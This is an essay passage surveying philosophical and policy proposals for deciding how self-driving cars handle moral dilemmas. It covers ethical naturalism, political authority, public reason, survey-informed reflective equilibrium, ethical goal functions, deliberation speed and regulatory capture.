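In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) look to the sciences for moral guidance and defend a form of ethical naturalism, the view that morality is part of the natural world. On their account, a community's moral norms grow out of its needs, circumstances and goals, and evolutionary biology, psychology and cognitive science can help explain how. They argue that this is not relativism, because the account rests on scientific evidence and has to change when the evidence does.

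Their proposal divides the decision among three levels. Countries would set general rules and harmonise them with their neighbours' rules. Manufacturers would then develop policies within those rules, and an independent ethics committee would have to approve each new model. Finally, buyers would choose from the remaining options after a realistic test, perhaps in virtual reality, and a trained person would go through their decisions with them. An owner who chose a slightly selfish policy would pay more for insurance.

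Arfini and colleagues think a variety of policies would also protect passengers from a game of "chicken". Suppose two reckless drivers block every lane of a bridge because they know an approaching car will drive off the edge to save the larger number of people. If cars follow different policies, the drivers cannot count on the car to do this.

The naturalist theory contributes less to this proposal than it first appears to. Psychologists may be able to explain why communities protect children, but a community that disagrees about how much risk other people should bear to protect them still has to choose. The role of buyers is also unclear. Arfini and colleagues reject the ethical knob and say that owners would adjust only their insurance policy, but they also say that the car may behave according to the policy its owner chose, which is hard to distinguish from a knob with a narrow range.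 Robotaxi passengers don't buy a car, and Arfini and colleagues leave fleets for later work.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

A doctor may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without the patient's consent. Likewise, even if a group of philosophers had found the correct rule for self-driving cars, they would still need the authority to impose it. Individual consent cannot provide that authority, because everyone on a street is exposed to the same cars.

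Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez conclude in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that the main questions about how self-driving cars should behave are political. They are not relativists. They ask the reader to suppose that someone has discovered the correct moral theory and that legislators have heard about it. Other experts would still tell the legislators that the theory was false. The legislators would have to act despite this disagreement, which the theory cannot resolve.

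Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues distinguish moral from political questions by who is asking and why. A driver who asks how far to put other people's interests before their own is asking a moral question. A legislator asks what "we" should do, given the community's ends and the means available. On this view, good politics serves those ends well. Legislators treat the public's moral beliefs as facts to take into account, like traffic volumes, rather than as premises for deciding what ought to be done.

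Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues apply this to a car that can either run over pedestrians or hit a wall. A community that wants to save as many lives as possible on its roads might require cars to protect pedestrians in most circumstances, because pedestrians are more vulnerable. They deny that this favours one part of society, since anyone may walk one day and ride in a car the next. They would also treat all the self-driving cars in a territory as one fleet under shared rules, so companies and owners could not choose their own ethics.

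Protecting pedestrians is a sensible rule, but it doesn't benefit everyone equally. An old woman who never uses a car gains more from it than a commuter who rarely walks. The rule also doesn't determine whether a car should hit a child or an adult when both are on foot.

A more serious difficulty is finding out what the community's ends are. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues treat this as mainly an empirical question. But people who disagree about whether cars may endanger one person to save five may well disagree about the community's ends for the same reasons. And if a community ranks the safety of some members very low, serving its ends well would mean neglecting those members. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that people can criticise such a policy as immoral, but they deny that moral criticism always takes priority over political judgement. A minority endangered by the policy would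 reasonably want a firmer guarantee of its safety.

### Rules that opponents can accept

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, try to keep moral limits on politics without choosing one moral theory. They start from Himmelreich's view that self-driving cars pose a political problem that calls for compromise. Keeling replies that people could agree on an immoral compromise, and that its immorality would be a reason to reject it.

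Brändle and Schmidt think both have a point. They take from Rawls the idea of reasonable pluralism, that free people who think carefully will still end up with different religions, philosophies and moral theories. A democratic state therefore cannot justify a rule about life and death by appealing to only one of these. It has to use public reason, giving reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept.

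The justification starts with moral commitments that citizens already share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. People then seek a reflective equilibrium among these commitments, and a rule for the cars is justified if it belongs to the resulting coherent system. For example, a Catholic may believe that life is sacred because God gave it, while a utilitarian cares only about well-being. The government should not base its rule on either belief, but both people may accept that everyone has a right to bodily integrity and that the state should not value citizens by their sex or wealth. This agreement is enough to justify forbidding cars to value people by sex or wealth.

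Shared commitments may not settle every hard case. Catholics and utilitarians can agree that the child and the adult both have a right to life and still disagree about whether the car may swerve. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that some societies share fewer commitments than others, which may affect what rules they can justify. They also think that whether a society should allow self-driving cars may depend partly on whether it can find justified rules for them. However, banning the cars also affects people's safety, and citizens may not share enough commitments to justify a ban either.

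Philosophers also disagree about public reason itself. Kugelberg's doctoral thesis, *Democratising Public Reason* (2021), objects that supporters of the idea have paid too little attention to democratic values. A government might, for instance, dismiss what a large majority wants because it considers the majority's reasons unacceptable to others. Andersson's *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason* examines two recent attempts to justify public reason, one based on citizens' political autonomy and the other on political community. He argues that in realistic circumstances these values will often count against it. People who reject public reason could therefore see it as one more contested theory that the state is imposing on them.

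Even so, public reason is useful as a test. A transport minister who has to explain a rule to cyclists, car owners and bereaved parents needs reasons they can accept without sharing the minister's philosophy.

### Combining surveys with moral theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which starts with data on what the public thinks. Researchers then discard answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions, or on a passing mood. They also check that respondents represent the population and had time to think and, where possible, that what people say matches what they do.

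Next, people deliberate about how well the remaining preferences fit with serious moral theories and principles. Citizens' juries can do this first, followed by policymakers working with ethicists, lawyers and technical experts. They look for a policy that several theories support, because more people can accept it and it is less likely to be wrong if one of the theories turns out to be false. A philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium would instead revise the theories until one wins. The policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

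Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with four preferences, the first three from the Moral Machine and the fourth from a separate study of scarce intensive care.

| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against trading lives | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
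| Save the young over the old | Against | For | Probably for, if the gap is large | Deliberate further |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps only for the most severe disabilities | Gather more evidence |

The intensive care study suggests why the size of an age gap might matter. Participants mostly chose to save the patient who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when one patient would live to 40 and the other to 41. When the choice was between one patient and five, 107 of 109 chose to save the five.

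The procedure can overrule a popular prejudice and still give the public real influence, but its result depends on which theories are on the list. Two theories, utilitarianism and contractualism, support saving more people, and one, Kantianism, does not. Adding a second theory that forbids trading lives would make the split even. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that moral philosophers take seriously after decades of debate. This is a reasonable filter, but it gives some of the power back to philosophers.

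### The procedure applied to the child and the adult

The public data appear mixed on whether a car should hit an adult on the pavement to spare a child in the road. Moral Machine respondents spared girls more often than adults, and most drivers in the Osnabrück experiment hit the adult on the pavement rather than the child in the road. But when Kallioinen and colleagues showed people one pedestrian ahead and another to the side, few wanted the car to swerve.

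Screening further weakens the case for the child. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's findings fairly robust, partly because different demographic groups agreed and because words and pictures produced the same results. In later studies, however, answers about age depended heavily on the question. Those studies also compared children with elderly people rather than with younger adults. The screened data suggest that people care about saving children, but not that they want cars to drive onto pavements with people on them to do it.

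The theories then lead to different answers. A utilitarian would count the child's additional years of life, but also the harm of making pavements less safe and cars less predictable. A contractualist who did not know whether they would be the child or the adult might prefer to save the child, or might decide that the age gap was too small to matter. The German commission's Kantian approach protects an uninvolved person on the pavement. The child's carelessness does not settle the matter, because a young child hardly deserves to die for it.

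Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. They suggest deliberators could give more weight to theories that reflect the public's views. In this case, that would count the preference for the child twice, once as evidence and again in weighting the theories. A citizens' jury could decide instead that cars should stay in their lane when the numbers are equal, because everyone needs to be able to rely on the pavement. That policy would be defensible and supported by public reasons, but the procedure would not have shown it to be the only correct one.

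The procedure is more decisive in other versions of the case. If the pavement is empty, the public and all three theories support swerving. If there are five children in the road, the public and two of the theories support saving them, and anyone who would protect the adult instead would have to explain why being on the pavement should outweigh saving four more lives.

### From judgements to software

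In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) want to study the moral judgements that cars might follow by using more realistic situations than trolley dilemmas. According to *Ditching the Trolley Problem*, a university announcement (Shipman, 2023), their plan is to collect people's judgements of traffic situations, use the data to develop algorithms, and then test how the algorithms perform.

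The testing stage matters because software can match people's survey answers and still drive badly. But the testers need a standard of good performance. If they measure only agreement with the original respondents, the software will pass even if it has learned their prejudices. If they use another standard, someone has to choose it, perhaps a citizens' jury.

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, suggest a more explicit way to put public values into software. They develop a 2021 proposal for "ethical goal functions", which describe mathematically how a society wants the cars to behave. Each function would suit the area where the cars operate, and people would update it as expectations changed. Manufacturers could still offer sporty or comfortable driving styles within its limits. The affected communities would help write the function, and a government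 agency would oversee the process so that voters could hold someone responsible.

A simple function with invented numbers might give a car 1,000 penalty points multiplied by the probability of injuring someone, 5 points for crossing a double white line and 0.1 points for each second of delay. If a pedestrian steps out and the car has a 10 per cent chance of injuring them by staying in lane, staying adds 100 points. Crossing the line adds 5 if the other side is clear, so the car crosses. Behind a slow cyclist, a 20-second delay adds only 2 points, so the car waits. If it expects to wait more than 50 seconds, however, it overtakes illegally. A community that objects to this would need a firm prohibition as well as a penalty.

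Reed and colleagues tried to discover such preferences through an online survey about a self-driving shuttle bus. They analysed 1,502 responses, in which people rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
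| It should avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even at some risk to passengers | 6.96 |
| It should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| It may take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

Reed and colleagues turned areas of broad agreement into "ethical red lines", such as that the cars should improve road safety, take no risks to save time or money, and protect all road users equally. These limits are useful, but the survey cannot be used to set the numbers in a goal function. For example, respondents strongly agreed that a bus may cross a white line to avoid a collision, but we cannot infer from this how likely the collision has to be. The averages also hide disagreement. When asked about putting passengers first, similar numbers of people chose the two lowest ratings and the two highest.

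### Whom people want to decide

In the shuttle bus survey, respondents aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those aged 55 to 64 to say they would trust technology companies to produce safe self-driving buses (average scores of 6.65 and 4.12). They also agreed more that government should not be heavy-handed with safety rules that might delay the industry (5.17 and 2.96).

The lower scores on the second statement more naturally suggest that older people want strict regulation, although Reed and colleagues interpret them as lower trust in government. Every age group above 24 disagreed with the statement on average. Most respondents came through Facebook, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country, but participants in the British government's workshops also wanted government to set the standard and did not want manufacturers to assess themselves. The evidence supports public regulation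 over company discretion, but it does not show which public body people would prefer, because neither study asked them to choose between an expert committee, a citizens' jury and a referendum.

### What changes when people have to give reasons

Supporters of deliberation hope that people will drop answers they cannot defend. The interviews for *All things equal* partly tested this, because the interviewers challenged each specialist's first answers. Eight specialists changed their minds about both stories, eight about only one, and 13 about neither. Another 11 wavered without committing to a new position, and the remaining six avoided giving clear answers.

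Many specialists did reconsider, but the interviewers had changed the facts as well as asking for reasons. Someone who would hit one pedestrian rather than another, then switches when told that a second person is standing beside the first, may have followed the same principle throughout. The interviews show more clearly that many people have not settled on a principle, which is a reason not to treat their first answers as firm convictions.

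Reed and colleagues found a sharper contrast between survey answers and discussion. Survey respondents wanted the bus to break road rules to avoid a collision, but participants in two London workshops strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles should always obey the rules. The workshops had only 15 participants, who may have understood the scenarios differently from the survey respondents, so discussion may not have caused the change. Still, a government relying on the survey alone would have written a different rule from one relying on the workshops. To find out which answer people keep after discussion, it would need larger groups, and ideally the same people before and after.

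### Is deliberation too slow?

One of the Swiss specialists warned that any decision made now will be obsolete in five or ten years, and that parliaments would have to approve any change to a law. Another worried that heavy requirements would hold back progress. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a long delay could lead to more deaths than a better rule for dilemmas would prevent.

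This is a strong reason to allow the cars on the road before everyone agrees about the child and the adult. A government can license cars under a provisional rule while a citizens' jury considers a better one. Parliament could put general principles, such as equal protection of road users, into law and let a regulator update the technical details. Manufacturers can change software after a car is sold, so an early rule need not last as long as the car.

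### Can powerful groups capture the process?

The other worry is that powerful people will control the result. Pölzler points out that organisers can change the wording of a survey, question only certain groups or suppress results they dislike. He thinks the danger is greater if cars' ethics change often, because an improper change is harder to notice among regular updates. Udo Di Fabio, who chaired the German commission, has suggested that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores.

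Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers may choose whichever moral theory or expert supports what they already wanted. Companies can also try to shape the rules. One of the Swiss specialists feared that a legal framework would become "a tool to attack the competition", but also thought that industry self-regulation would be too weak.

Governments can make capture harder by selecting jurors at random, publishing survey questions before anyone answers them, and letting independent researchers examine the data. Savulescu and colleagues also call for collecting and auditing the decisions that cars make on the road, which would help show whether the software follows the agreed policy. None of this guarantees an honest result, particularly under a government that controls the auditors. Leaving the decision to manufacturers would not solve the problem, because they would be writing a rule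 in which they have a financial interest.
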